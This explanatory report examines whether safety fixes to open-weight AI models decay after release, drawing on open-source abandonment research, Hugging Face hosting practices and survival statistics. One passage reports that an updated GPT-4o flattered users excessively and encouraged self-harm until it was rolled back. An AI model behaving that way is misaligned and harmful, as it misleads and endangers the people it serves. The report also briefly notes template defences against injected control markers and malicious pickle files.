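# Open-source project life cycles and the upkeep of open-weight AI models: do safety fixes decay after release, and who maintains them?

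## What open weights are, and what it means to maintain them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer sets these weights through training, which repeatedly adjusts them using examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples.

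Models have faults, as all software does. Some give dangerous instructions they were meant to refuse, and some run inside programs that leak their users' data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix the fault there for every user at once. If it has published the weights, it can only release a fix and hope that people download it. Open-source software has worked this way for decades, and many projects have ended when their maintainers drifted away and nobody replaced them. This raises the questions of whether the pattern of abandonment in open-source software predicts how the upkeep of open-weight models declines, and who finds faults, makes fixes and gets them to the copies people use.

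### Weights, source code and hosted models

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. They describe seven levels of access, ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, paid programming interfaces and downloadable weights, to releases of weights, data and code without restrictions on use.

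For repair, the difference between code and weights matters more than the licence. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line, change it and show others exactly what changed, but nobody can do this with weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call weights "trained" artifacts, whose behaviour no one can infer by inspection, as opposed to "symbolic" ones such as scripts and configuration files. Changing how a model behaves generally requires more training, then testing to check whether it worked. Even a fully open release does not make a model as easy to repair as ordinary software, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

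Weights also need a runtime, the ordinary software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Common runtimes include Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM. A prompt template, a short text file, arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages in the layout the model requires. Operators may add filters that check the model's inputs or outputs. Any of these parts can have a fault or be changed to fix one.

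Finally, people change the models they download. A derived model is one made from another by further training, merging, compression or a similar step. The most common reason to compress a model is to run it on cheaper hardware. A quantised copy does this by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves the memory needed but permanently loses some detail. The copy usually keeps the original's name, though its numerical behaviour differs slightly.

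### What Hugging Face hosts

Most open weights are distributed through one company's website, Hugging Face. Its *Hub documentation* puts the number of models there at over 3 million. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder under version control, where every change is saved as a "commit" in a public history. This structure closely resembles that of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and the similarity is one reason to expect models to follow the same maintenance patterns as software.

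Each repository can have a model card, a text file describing the model, its intended uses and its limits. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes two labels that matter for upkeep, which the uploader can add to the card. "Base model" names the model or models from which this one derives, and "new version" puts a link to a successor on the old model's page. Neither label transfers files between repositories. Since Hugging Face suggests that developers put quantised versions in a separate repository, a commit to the original leaves those versions unchanged.

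Outsiders can open a discussion on a model's page or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change for the owner to accept. Owners can switch both off, according to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*. An unaccepted pull request stays on the site, but people who copy the repository do not receive it by default. A volunteer's correct fix for a neglected model can therefore be public and still reach almost nobody.

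### Kinds of safety fix

A safety fix is any change meant to correct a security flaw or harmful behaviour in a released model or in the software that runs it. The kinds of fixes vary widely in who can make them and what resources they require.

| Kind of fix | Who can make it | Computing needed | What the holder of a copy must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix in the runtime | The runtime's maintainers, or a programmer who sends them a patch | An ordinary computer | Install the new version |
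| Corrected configuration, prompt template or file format | The developer, the maker of a derived model, or a volunteer | An ordinary computer, with enough memory to convert large files | Replace a small file, or download the weights again |
| New weights | Usually the developer; outsiders can train the published weights further | From a few specialised chips to thousands | Download everything again and redo any modifications |
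| Separate filter model | Anyone able to train a smaller model | Moderate for training, little for use | Install it and leave it switched on |
| Small add-on file (adapter) | Anyone with the weights and suitable examples | Modest | Load it with the exact model it was made for |
| Warning or withdrawal notice | The finder, the developer or the hosting site | None | See it and act on it |

Maintenance can mean fixing the runtime code without changing any model's weights. In 2026 the security company Cyera found that a malformed model file could make Ollama read past the end of the file's data and expose whatever was next in memory, including other users' conversations and passwords for other services. Ollama 0.17.1 fixed this by checking the sizes that a file declares against its real size.

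*Configuration, template and format.* *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* is a reworked prompt template for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published outside OpenAI. It fixes crashes and adds checks against users who insert control markers into their text to make the model treat it as instructions. Many template corrections are unrelated to safety, so a count of template changes would overstate the number of safety fixes. For example, *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, also made by outsiders, mostly repairs failures in local use. File formats matter because pickle, an older Python format for weights, can carry runnable code. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Republishing legitimate weights in safetensors, a format that holds only the numbers and their description, lets users refuse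 pickle files altogether.

The cost of producing new weights depends on the fault being fixed. If a model knows something dangerous but should decline to discuss it, further training on examples of refusal may be enough, and a small team can often afford that. If the model should not have the knowledge at all, the fix is harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that developers may discover only at the end of a long training run that they filtered the data badly. They may then have to train again from scratch. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus took 4,096 high-end chips and 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Few organisations train models from scratch, and volunteers will not do it for an abandoned project.

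A filter can be a model, such as OpenAI's free Privacy Filter, which marks personal data in a text so that an operator can black it out. It can also be a plain list. The use policy for Apertus, as quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, promises a regularly updated file that removes people's personal data from the output after they ask for deletion, and advises users to download and apply it every six months. In July 2026 the model page, Swiss AI's *Apertus*, still read "Currently no output filter is provided." Perhaps nobody had asked for a deletion, but the arrangement relies on every user remembering to check for a new file.

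A developer could also leave a model's weights alone and release an add-on file containing an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. If the model refuses to write malicious software when asked in English but complies in Portuguese, for example, the developer could train the adapter on refusals in Portuguese. The download would be a small fraction of the model's size. But an adapter works only with the exact weights it was trained on, and its behaviour on another version is undefined.

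*A warning* can be an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, or just a link to a newer version. Hugging Face's own example of its "new version" label links the third release of a small community model to the fourth. A hosting site can go further and delete a model, which stops casual downloaders but does not affect existing copies.

### From discovery to the user's machine

The Ollama flaw shows how ordinary software gets fixed, and that this process has delays too. According to the timeline in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and had no acknowledgement until 25 February, when Ollama shared a fix. The next day Cyera's researcher warned that users would not know the update was urgent if it was not marked as a security fix. Marking it took 68 days. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of flaws, gives 25 February as the date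 the matter became public and 4 May as the date of the entry itself.

After that, the usual software security processes could take over. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* is a machine-readable notice listing the affected versions, so automatic tools can flag projects that still use them. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* is a distributor's own assessment for its customers. Projects that build on Ollama update their copy through requests such as *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*. Somebody still has to install the update, and Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. The Windows application checks for updates by default, but The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the updater did not verify that an update was genuine. That flaw had not yet been fixed, so the article advised Windows users to install the latest fixes and turn off automatic updates.

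A provider can fix a hosted model without users having to install anything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The same control also lets a provider make a model worse without asking users. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no way for customers to return to the earlier version.

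Suppose that evaluators find the GPT-4o fault in downloaded weights instead. They can report it on the model's page, if the owner has left discussions on and still reads them. The developer then has to be willing to retrain and retest an old release, when it may well have moved its staff and chips to the next model. If it does publish new weights, it may put them in the same repository or release them as a new model under a new name. Some loading tools check for a newer commit whenever they start with an internet connection, so they can download a change in the same repository without the user asking for it. A file already saved on someone's disk doesn't change, and users will find a model released under a new name only if they look for it.

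A fix can also stall at derived models, because the maker of each quantised copy has to convert the new weights and upload them again. A commit list kept by Palo Alto Networks (2026) shows a developer at Unsloth, a team that publishes quantised models, adding an "official chat template update" to a copy of Google's Gemma 4 on 17 July 2026. Commits with the same label reached another copy in Palo Alto Networks' lists on 18 July and a third on 24 July. Even with an attentive maintainer, this small and apparently functional update took three separate commits over a week. A runtime can then undo such an update. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a reply suggests that the service passing models from Hugging Face to Ollama was probably supplying a cut-down template, although the model file contained the full one.

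Users have to install fixes themselves. When Unsloth corrected its Gemma 4 files in April 2026, people running them had to download them again, according to AI Productivity's *Unsloth Pushes Updated Gemma 4 GGUFs*. Anyone who has trained an adapter on the old weights has a reason not to update, since new weights may break it. Users also get little prompting to update. An outdated software library often triggers an error or a warning from a scanning tool, whereas Cesarano and Monperrus observe that AI systems fail silently, with the model still producing plausible answers.

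These stopping points fall into three groups, and the evidence about each comes from different sources. Fix supply is whether anyone makes a fix. Fix uptake is whether the fix reaches a given copy. Fix persistence is whether it still works after someone modifies that copy, for instance by training it further or compressing it. A fix protects a copy only if all three conditions hold, so the shares multiply. As an invented example, if developers fixed half of the faults reported to them, each fix reached 30% of copies, and 80% of those copies kept the fix through later changes, then a reported fault would be corrected in about 12% of copies (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8). Maintenance decay, the decline over time in the work of correcting and updating a released project or model, lowers supply most directly. It can also lower uptake when the people who convert and repackage models lose interest. Persistence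 depends mainly on what users do to their copies, so a fix can stop working in some copies even while its developer is still maintaining the model.

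## Why model upkeep might or might not follow the pattern of software upkeep

The history of open-source software is a good guide to the upkeep of models only if both decline for the same reasons. Some reasons are probably shared, since software and models both depend on a few people with limited time, and both are used in a world that changes after their release. But weights are harder to repair than code, and developers have strong reasons to move on to the next model. Users may move on quickly too, which would make abandonment less harmful.

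### Why software in use needs constant work

The best-known theory of software maintenance began with OS/360, an IBM operating system for large computers. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 sets of release data and found that the system's size, complexity and cost kept rising. They noted that software needs upkeep because hardware changes, businesses want new functions and users find faults, not because it wears out as machinery does. They concluded that a system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper "to freeze and recreate it".

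Lehman later expanded this work into eight laws of software evolution, which apply to programs that solve a problem in the real world. The table follows the list in Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*. The table's last column is an extrapolation to open-weight models, which Lehman did not discuss.

| Law and year | For software | For released weights |
|---|---|---|
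| Continuing change (1974) | Without adaptation, a system becomes less satisfactory | Likely to hold |
| Increasing complexity (1974) | Changes make a system more complex unless someone works to prevent it | Doubtful for weights that nobody edits; plausible for the templates, filters and adapters around them |
| Self-regulation (1974) | Feedback keeps a system's growth fairly regular | No clear counterpart, since released weights do not grow |
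| Stable work rate (1980) | Average activity stays constant over a system's life | Doubtful if developers leave soon after release |
| Conservation of familiarity (1980) | Growth per release stays steady, because people can absorb only so much change | No clear counterpart |
| Continuing growth (1980) | Users need more functions over time | Developers mostly meet this need with a new model |
| Declining quality (1996) | Quality appears to fall without rigorous maintenance | Likely to hold |
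| Feedback system (1996) | Users, managers and programmers all influence how a system develops | More plausible for a series of models than for one release |

The main reasons to expect model upkeep to resemble software upkeep are continuing change and declining quality. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman explains that every program contains assumptions about the world, and that more of them become false as the world changes. A program can therefore start to behave incorrectly even though nobody has changed it. The same should be true of model weights. If a developer trains a model to resist the known tricks for getting round its refusals, and someone then publishes a new trick, the model becomes less safe even though its weights haven't changed.

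These laws explain why a system needs work much better than they predict whether anyone will do it. A large company maintained OS/360, and the law of a stable work rate describes a team that keeps working. The evidence is also thin. Critics objected that the laws might reflect only IBM or the technology of the 1970s, and that the analysis was not statistically significant. Lehman replied that no statistical basis had ever been claimed for the laws, since the five or so systems studied provided about twenty data points at best. The results of a later study of a financial transaction system agreed with the laws or, as Lehman and colleagues put it more carefully, did not contradict them. This evidence is enough to expect that models will need upkeep, but not to predict how fast that upkeep will decline.

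### The people and companies behind the work

Many open-source projects rely on core maintainers, the few people whose departure would leave nobody able to run the project. Their work can be tedious. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides from his talk to network engineers, describes a flood of fake vulnerability reports written by AI and the burnout from rejecting them all day. Curl stopped paying for reported flaws on 1 February 2026. The reports have since become much better, but each still takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix.

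Other maintainers are under similar strain. In a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that AI coding tools are creating more review work while many projects lack reliable funding. Outside help can reduce the load. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

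Volunteers who convert models or correct their templates could tire for the same reasons. Fixing the weights themselves looks more expensive than fixing software. According to Stenberg's slides, curl's maintainers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it. A model developer also has to assess the report, perhaps by running many variations of a prompt to see how often the fault appears, but then has to retrain and retest the model.

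Company backing helps a project only while the company's plans include it. Lehman observes that a software team works inside an organisation whose goals extend far beyond the system the team is building. A company may release weights to attract customers or researchers, and a newer model may attract them better than a repaired old one.

### Why weights might fare worse than code

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) makes the fullest argument that models differ from open-source software. Programmers improve a shared codebase one change at a time, and a newcomer can start with a small correction. Weights are the finished output of a training run, so outsiders can clarify the documentation but have few ways to improve the model itself. The people who gather around a model are therefore mostly users asking for help, and few become the next maintainers.

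The developer could still issue new weights, but its computing power is finite, and Choksi and colleagues see little incentive to use it on an old model when it could go towards a better one. They offer this as an explanation for the short bursts of activity they found on model pages, but did not measure it in developers' budgets. It is plausible, and it fits Belady and Lehman's first law well. Owners may patch ordinary software for decades before starting again becomes cheaper, but with weights that point may come within months of release.

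Better tools might weaken this argument. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models are rarely built collaboratively in large part because the usual version-control tools treat a set of weights as one opaque file. Those tools store the whole file again when a contributor changes a few parameters, and they cannot merge two people's changes. The paper's tool, also called Git-Theta, divides the weights into groups, stores only what changed and can combine separate contributions, for example by averaging them. At the time, Hugging Face held more than 10,000 variants of BERT, an early language model, and the paper asks what people could achieve by combining that work.

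Such a tool makes a fix easier to send and store, but someone still has to train it and check that the merged model has no new faults. A reviewer can see which groups of numbers changed, but cannot tell from that what the model will now do. Two years later, Choksi and colleagues still described models as rarely updated. Few developers may have adopted such tools, but the work of training and testing seems to be the larger obstacle.

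Forks are another safeguard that may work less well for models. A fork is a separate version of a project, developed by others from a copy. It lets dissatisfied contributors carry on without the owner, as when much of the OpenOffice community moved to LibreOffice. Choksi and colleagues argue that model communities usually leave for a newer release before anyone can organise a fork. People often copy and modify models, but mostly to adapt them to a task or to cheaper hardware. This tends to spread users across many versions, whereas continuing a project without its owner requires them to gather around one.

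This argument is strongest for fixes that need a lot of computing power. One volunteer can correct a prompt template, and a runtime is ordinary software that others can fork. Upkeep of those parts could follow the software pattern even if upkeep of the weights stops much sooner.

### Do users really move on?

If everyone switched to a safer successor, it would hardly matter that nobody was fixing the old model. Choksi and colleagues think switching is much easier for models than for software. They cite research showing that migrating from one web framework (a toolkit for building websites) to another could take a team as long as it had spent using the old one. When switching takes that much work, people keep using the old software and have a reason to maintain it.

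Evidence from hosted models supports part of this. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined code changes on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. The median switch added six lines of code where an application only sent prompts to a model. The median was 693 lines where the developers had trained the old model further, though Kim had only 62 such cases.

Switching models can require more than changing lines of code. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), engineers describing their company's method note that a prompt written for one model may work badly with another, so a fair test has to adapt the prompt too. Other parts of a system can also depend on the model. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a search index, which works only with the model that encoded its entries, and note that no standard tool tracks such dependencies.

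More importantly, people can put off even an easy switch. Kim estimates that 82% of switches came after the provider's shutdown date. The share was only 13% for one service where OpenAI gave a year's notice, so deadlines and warning time matter. But downloaded weights have no shutdown date. They keep working for as long as the owner has a machine to run them, so the owner may never have a pressing reason to replace them. Kim's figures leave out applications whose developers never switched.

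Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives applications access to many models, are mixed on how long people keep using a model. *State of AI* (2026) found that most groups of new users left a model quickly, and no group stayed with Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick for long. Yet about 40% of certain early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both closed models, were still active five months later. Some people who left DeepSeek's models came back after a month or more. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of OpenRouter applications used two or more models in the latest month studied, so most did not have a second model already in use. OpenRouter's data do not cover models running on people's own machines, which are the hardest copies to fix.

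The ease of switching models is therefore a weak reason to expect old ones to disappear. A business with a working system leaves it alone, even though enthusiasts may try every release.

### How fast use and maintenance decline

In a simple model, the average share of copies protected against a fault is the product of three rates: the share of faults that get a fix, the share of copies that receive each fix, and the share of those copies in which the fix lasts. The model comes from no published study, and all its numbers are invented. If the rates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, about 22% of copies are protected. Fixing every fault would raise that only to 28%, because most copies would still not receive the fixes. If the developer stops work and nobody takes over, no copies are protected against faults found afterwards.

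To add time, suppose that people are running N copies of various models at the start. Let U be the half-life of use, the time in which half of those copies go out of use. Let M be the half-life of maintenance, the time in which half of the copies lose anyone making fixes for them. If the two happen independently, the number of copies in use but no longer maintained after time t is:

**N × 2^(−t/U) × (1 − 2^(−t/M))**

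If maintenance has a half-life of two months, it has ended for about 98% of copies after a year. If use has a half-life of 24 months, about 71% of copies are still in use by then, so about 70% of the N copies are both in use and unmaintained. If use also has a half-life of two months, that figure is only about 1.5%, so fast abandonment does little harm when use ends just as fast.

If use and maintenance both have half-lives of two months, a quarter of the original copies are in use and unmaintained after two months. Over the whole life of the copies, the fraction of running time without maintenance is U/(U + M), where U is the half-life of use and M is the half-life of maintenance. That fraction is half in this case and 92% when use has a half-life of 24 months. Doubling the maintenance half-life to four months would reduce the 92% only to 86%, so a few more months of support barely help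 when people keep models for years.

An average can also hide a small group of copies that stay in use much longer than the rest. Suppose that 80% of copies have a half-life of use of two months and the other 20% have one of 24 months. After a year, about 15% of all copies are still in use and unmaintained, and more than nine-tenths of those belong to the long-lived minority. A researcher who saw most users leave in the first few months could easily miss this minority.

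The formula leaves out people who start using a model after its maintainers have gone, and they could make the number of exposed copies rise again. It also assumes that use shrinks by the same proportion each month. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tracked how many fine-tuned versions people made of each model. They needed separate parameters for how soon interest peaked and how fast it faded, and some models had sudden surges that did not fit simple exponential decay. Use and maintenance are also not fully independent, since users may leave because fixes have stopped, and maintainers may stay because they still have users.

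Finally, the formula gives every copy equal weight. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads, so losing the maintainer of one popular model could matter more than losing the maintainers of thousands of obscure ones. The risk also depends on who runs a copy. A neglected model answering patients' questions at a clinic could do more harm than one on a hobbyist's laptop, and someone who wants to use a model for a crime can refuse the fix.

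## How open-source software projects are abandoned, and who takes them over

Researchers can measure how long people maintain ordinary software because a project's public history on GitHub records who changed what and when. They have studied how often projects lose their core maintainers, how often somebody takes over, and what the people who depend on the software do next. Most of these counts are based on commits, releases or notices, which show whether anyone is working on a project but not necessarily whether anyone is fixing its security flaws.

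### When the core maintainers leave

A project's "truck factor" is the number of people whose loss, for example if they were hit by a truck, would put the project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They started with the 500 most-starred projects in each of six programming languages and removed those with short or incomplete histories. For each year of a project's life, they identified the main author of every file, based on who created it and how many of the later changes each person made. They defined the core maintainers as the smallest group who were main authors of at least half the files. That group was one person in 57% of projects and two people in another 25%.

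In 315 projects, or 16%, every core maintainer left at some point. Of these losses, 59% came in the first two years of development. 128 of the projects (41%) recovered by gaining new core maintainers, nearly always just one. The new maintainer usually arrived within a year, and recovery became less likely after that. In about half of the recoveries, the new core maintainers had all contributed to the project before, and in 41% they were all newcomers. Larger projects did not seem more likely to recover. The projects that recovered had a median of 32 developers when their core maintainers left, compared with 47 for those that did not, and they were about a year younger.

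The projects that never recovered still received a median of 126 commits after the loss, so someone checking for recent activity would have found some. Those commits came from people who made small contributions and did not take charge.

The 41% figure probably makes takeover look more common than it is. Avelino and colleagues counted a maintainer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit. If a sole maintainer stops and nobody else commits, those two commits are the same, so the maintainer isn't counted as gone. The count therefore over-represents projects that still had some outside help. The researchers also excluded projects that openly described themselves as unmaintained. Some error runs in the other direction, since 18% of core maintainers had at some point returned after a gap of more than a year.

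They then surveyed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. The most common motive, which 53% gave, was that they were using the software themselves. The obstacle they mentioned most was lack of time, followed by lack of access to the main repository, often because the one person who could grant it had disappeared. Package registries have procedures for such cases, but according to Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, these routinely take longer than copying the code and renaming it.

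Handovers can also fail after somebody volunteers. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, examined 104 popular projects that their maintainers had abandoned but did not consider finished. Two owners had found successors, who then made only minor commits. In five other projects, volunteers offered to become core developers, but the owners ignored them or did not accept; one owner wanted to see a roadmap first. Any rescue attempts in a sample of failed projects will have failed, so Coelho and Valente also looked at 348 projects that had come close to failing, with five commits or fewer in a year. A year later, 182 had failed and 35 were clearly recovering, 14 of those with new core developers.

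Forks rarely continued the development of a failed project. The 104 failed projects had a median of 400 forks, but most of these were probably backups or places to prepare a small change. For three-quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had no more than 13 stars. Two forks did become substantial projects, one of which belonged to Google.

Users of a model have the same motive to take over its upkeep as users of a software library, but an outsider also needs chips and training data to repair the weights. The 41% figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit for weights than as a forecast. It may be more accurate for runtimes and conversion tools, which are ordinary software.

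### Why maintainers stop

Coelho and Valente asked developers why they had stopped maintaining their projects. The most common reason among the 104 failed projects was a stronger competitor (27 projects), often an official tool from Google or Apple that did the same job. Twenty projects had become obsolete, and 14 relied on outdated technology. In 18 projects the main contributor ran out of time, and in 18 the main contributor lost interest. Only three projects failed because of conflicts between developers.

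Many projects stop because something better exists. In 19 of the failed projects, the owners had pointed people to another project.

Maintainers' time and interest also depend on events outside the project. Miller, Widder and colleagues, in *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, wrote to 702 people who had contributed heavily to open-source projects for at least 18 months and then almost entirely stopped. They received 151 usable answers, many giving more than one reason. The most common reason, given by 37 people, was a new job that did not support open-source work. The next most common were a change of role or project (25), loss of interest (24) and lack of time for personal reasons (23). Sixteen people cited a lack of support from peers.

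To check these answers against behaviour, Miller and colleagues used public CVs to compare 103 people who had stopped contributing with 103 similar contributors who had not. People who had recently started or left a job or course were about two and a half times as likely to stop at any given moment as similar people who had not (hazard ratio 2.48). The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and its standard error implies a range of about 1.4 to 4.6. Doing more support work than average, such as answering users' problems, had no statistically clear effect, although maintainers who quit often blame it. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

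Many maintainers have little to keep them from quitting. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) cites a 2024 poll of more than 400 maintainers by the security company Tidelift. Six in ten described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and over a third had considered quitting.

The best statistical evidence links company involvement to a higher risk of abandonment, although some maintainers in Avelino and colleagues' survey saw little risk because a company backed their project. *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects* (Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb, 2018) followed 46,547 packages in PyPI, the Python package index, and defined a package as "dormant" if it averaged less than one commit a month over a year. After the first six months, packages that received more than a tenth of their commits from company or foundation email addresses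 were about 15% more likely to go dormant at any given time than otherwise similar packages. Packages with the same level of university involvement were about 25% less likely to do so. In interviews, maintainers said that companies bring resources but later withdraw them. One said that company engineers would have "a finite time with us" and so could not do critical work.

This is a correlation, and companies may take part in riskier projects. But it is a reason not to assume that an open-weight model will get long-term support just because a large company released it.

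### How long projects last

Averaging the lifespans of projects that have ended underestimates how long projects last, because it leaves out those still going. Survival analysis includes these projects up to the last date on which researchers know they were active. Statisticians call them censored observations, meaning that the end, if there is one, falls outside the study period. Here is a small invented example.

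| Project | Months observed | State at the end of observation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Abandoned |
| B | 12 | Abandoned |
| C | 18 | Still maintained |
| D | 24 | Abandoned |
| E | 36 | Still maintained |

When A ends at six months, four of the five projects remain, so estimated survival is 80%. B ends at 12 months, leaving three of those four, and survival falls to 60%. C leaves the calculation at 18 months but isn't counted as having ended. Only D and E are still under observation at 24 months, when D ends and survival halves to 30%. A graph of these figures over time is a survival curve. The half-life is when the curve first falls to 50% or below, which here is 24 months. Averaging the three completed lifespans would have given only 14 months.

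The largest set of real lifespans comes from Maven Central, the main public store of libraries for the Java programming language. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 403,048 libraries first released between 2014 and 2023. A library counted as abandoned if it had no release in the study's last two years, and its abandonment was dated to its final release. Roughly a quarter of the libraries created between 2015 and 2021 published their final release in the year they first appeared. By the end of the following year, the share was between 39.7% and 48.1%. The next table follows the 36,440 libraries created in 2018. Its last column, calculated from the published shares, gives the risk of abandonment in each year for libraries that had lasted until then.

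| By the end of | Not yet abandoned | Abandoned that year, as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| 2019 | 51.9% | 29.6% |
| 2020 | 40.6% | 21.8% |
| 2021 | 32.9% | 19.0% |

Half of these libraries were abandoned within about two years of their first release. The risk then fell, so a library that had lasted two years was less likely to be abandoned than a new one. A single half-life assumes a constant risk, so it would overstate early survival or understate late survival.

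The Maven figures include finished libraries that needed no further releases, which makes abandonment look more common. But they exclude libraries with only one release, many of which their owners probably abandoned right away. Two years without a release seems to be a good sign that releases have ended, since only 6.6% of libraries ever released again after a gap that long.

Popular packages are abandoned much less often. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 JavaScript packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They found that 15% were abandoned during that period. They counted a package as abandoned only if its maintainers had announced the end, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years of no activity. Because the study covered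 six years, the researchers could detect the second kind only in the middle two. The true share must therefore be higher than 15%, though it is hard to say by how much.

The gap between npm and Maven comes partly from these definitions and partly from the choice of popular packages. The average for all libraries overstates the risk of abandonment for a hospital that relies on one famous library. Models will have the same problem. A few of them account for most downloads, so a survival curve for every model on Hugging Face would mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses.

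### What users of abandoned software do

When a project is abandoned, the people who depend on it can switch to something else, copy the code and maintain it themselves, or keep using it. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We’re Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had faced this choice. Many asked around for an alternative and moved to the one the community had settled on. A few had prepared, for instance by using a package in only one part of their code so that it would be easy to replace. Most had little guidance and worked by trial and error.

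One developer could often save the others effort, for example by writing a guide to switching, but each has other work and would rather someone else wrote it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and it also applies to neglected models. A hundred companies may each need a corrected copy of a model, but none wants to make, test and publish it.

In the npm study, Miller and colleagues searched nearly all public code for active projects that depended directly on a package when its maintainers abandoned it. Only 18% of these projects removed the package during the period studied, and those that did tended to be slow. Projects that did not keep their other packages up to date were less likely to remove the abandoned one, and so more likely to stay exposed. The search could not cover private code, where habits may differ.

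Some of the other 82% may have had good reason to wait. *Designing Abandabot* is based on interviews with 22 maintainers about a tool to warn of abandoned packages. How much an abandonment mattered to them depended on how deeply their code relied on the package, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed, and outside pressures. A small formatting tool can stay in place for years without trouble, but an abandoned package that checks passwords is riskier to keep.

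At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package if its maintainers had announced that they had stopped maintaining it, for example with a notice at the top of its page or with GitHub's "archived" label. Without an announcement, developers have to guess from the date of the last commit whether a package is still maintained. Writing a notice takes a few minutes. A developer that stops supporting an open-weight model could post a similar notice on the model card, though people who have already downloaded the files may never see it.

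### Quiet projects and unfixed flaws

An inactive project may be finished rather than abandoned. Coelho and Valente collected 154 explanations for why work had stopped, and 17 were that the project was complete. One developer expected a tool built on very stable foundations to need no updates for many years. Valiev and colleagues heard a similar argument about a Python library for sending email, which implements a standard that had not changed in 30 years. They warn that not all dormant projects are abandoned, and their statistics cannot separate abandoned projects from those that are only dormant.

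Finished code can still contain a flaw that nobody has found, so it still needs someone to answer reports and publish fixes. Avelino and colleagues read the front pages of the 187 projects that had not recovered from losing their core maintainers. One project described itself as feature-complete, and its maintainers still fixed bugs. It would look nearly dead by commit count, but it may be in good shape for a user worried about security.

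People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an active project is being well maintained. Third Bit describes projects in which every recent commit comes from an automatic tool that updates version numbers. In others, an exhausted maintainer merges spelling corrections but leaves anything difficult open indefinitely. Such a project can look healthy enough to discourage volunteers from taking over.

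Responses to bug reports come closer to measuring real upkeep. *What About Our Bug?* covers 30,340 reports to 500 of the most depended-upon JavaScript packages on npm. In the median project, maintainers responded to 70% of the reports they received. That is a good record, but it is weak evidence about obscure packages. A response also isn't necessarily a fix, and most bugs have nothing to do with security.

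Even good maintainers cannot make people install a fix. Log4j is a widely used Java library that records what a program is doing. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, that let attackers take over a server by sending it a short piece of text. If the program recorded that text, Log4j could fetch and run the attacker's code. The project was still actively maintained, and its volunteers released a fix within days, then more later that month because the first was incomplete. Governments and newspapers around the world told people to update.

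Although the fix came quickly, many programs stayed vulnerable because they did not adopt it. Programs often get Log4j through another library, so the people running them may not know it is there. Maven Central also keeps old releases available, because deleting them would break software that depends on them, and developers kept downloading vulnerable versions for years.

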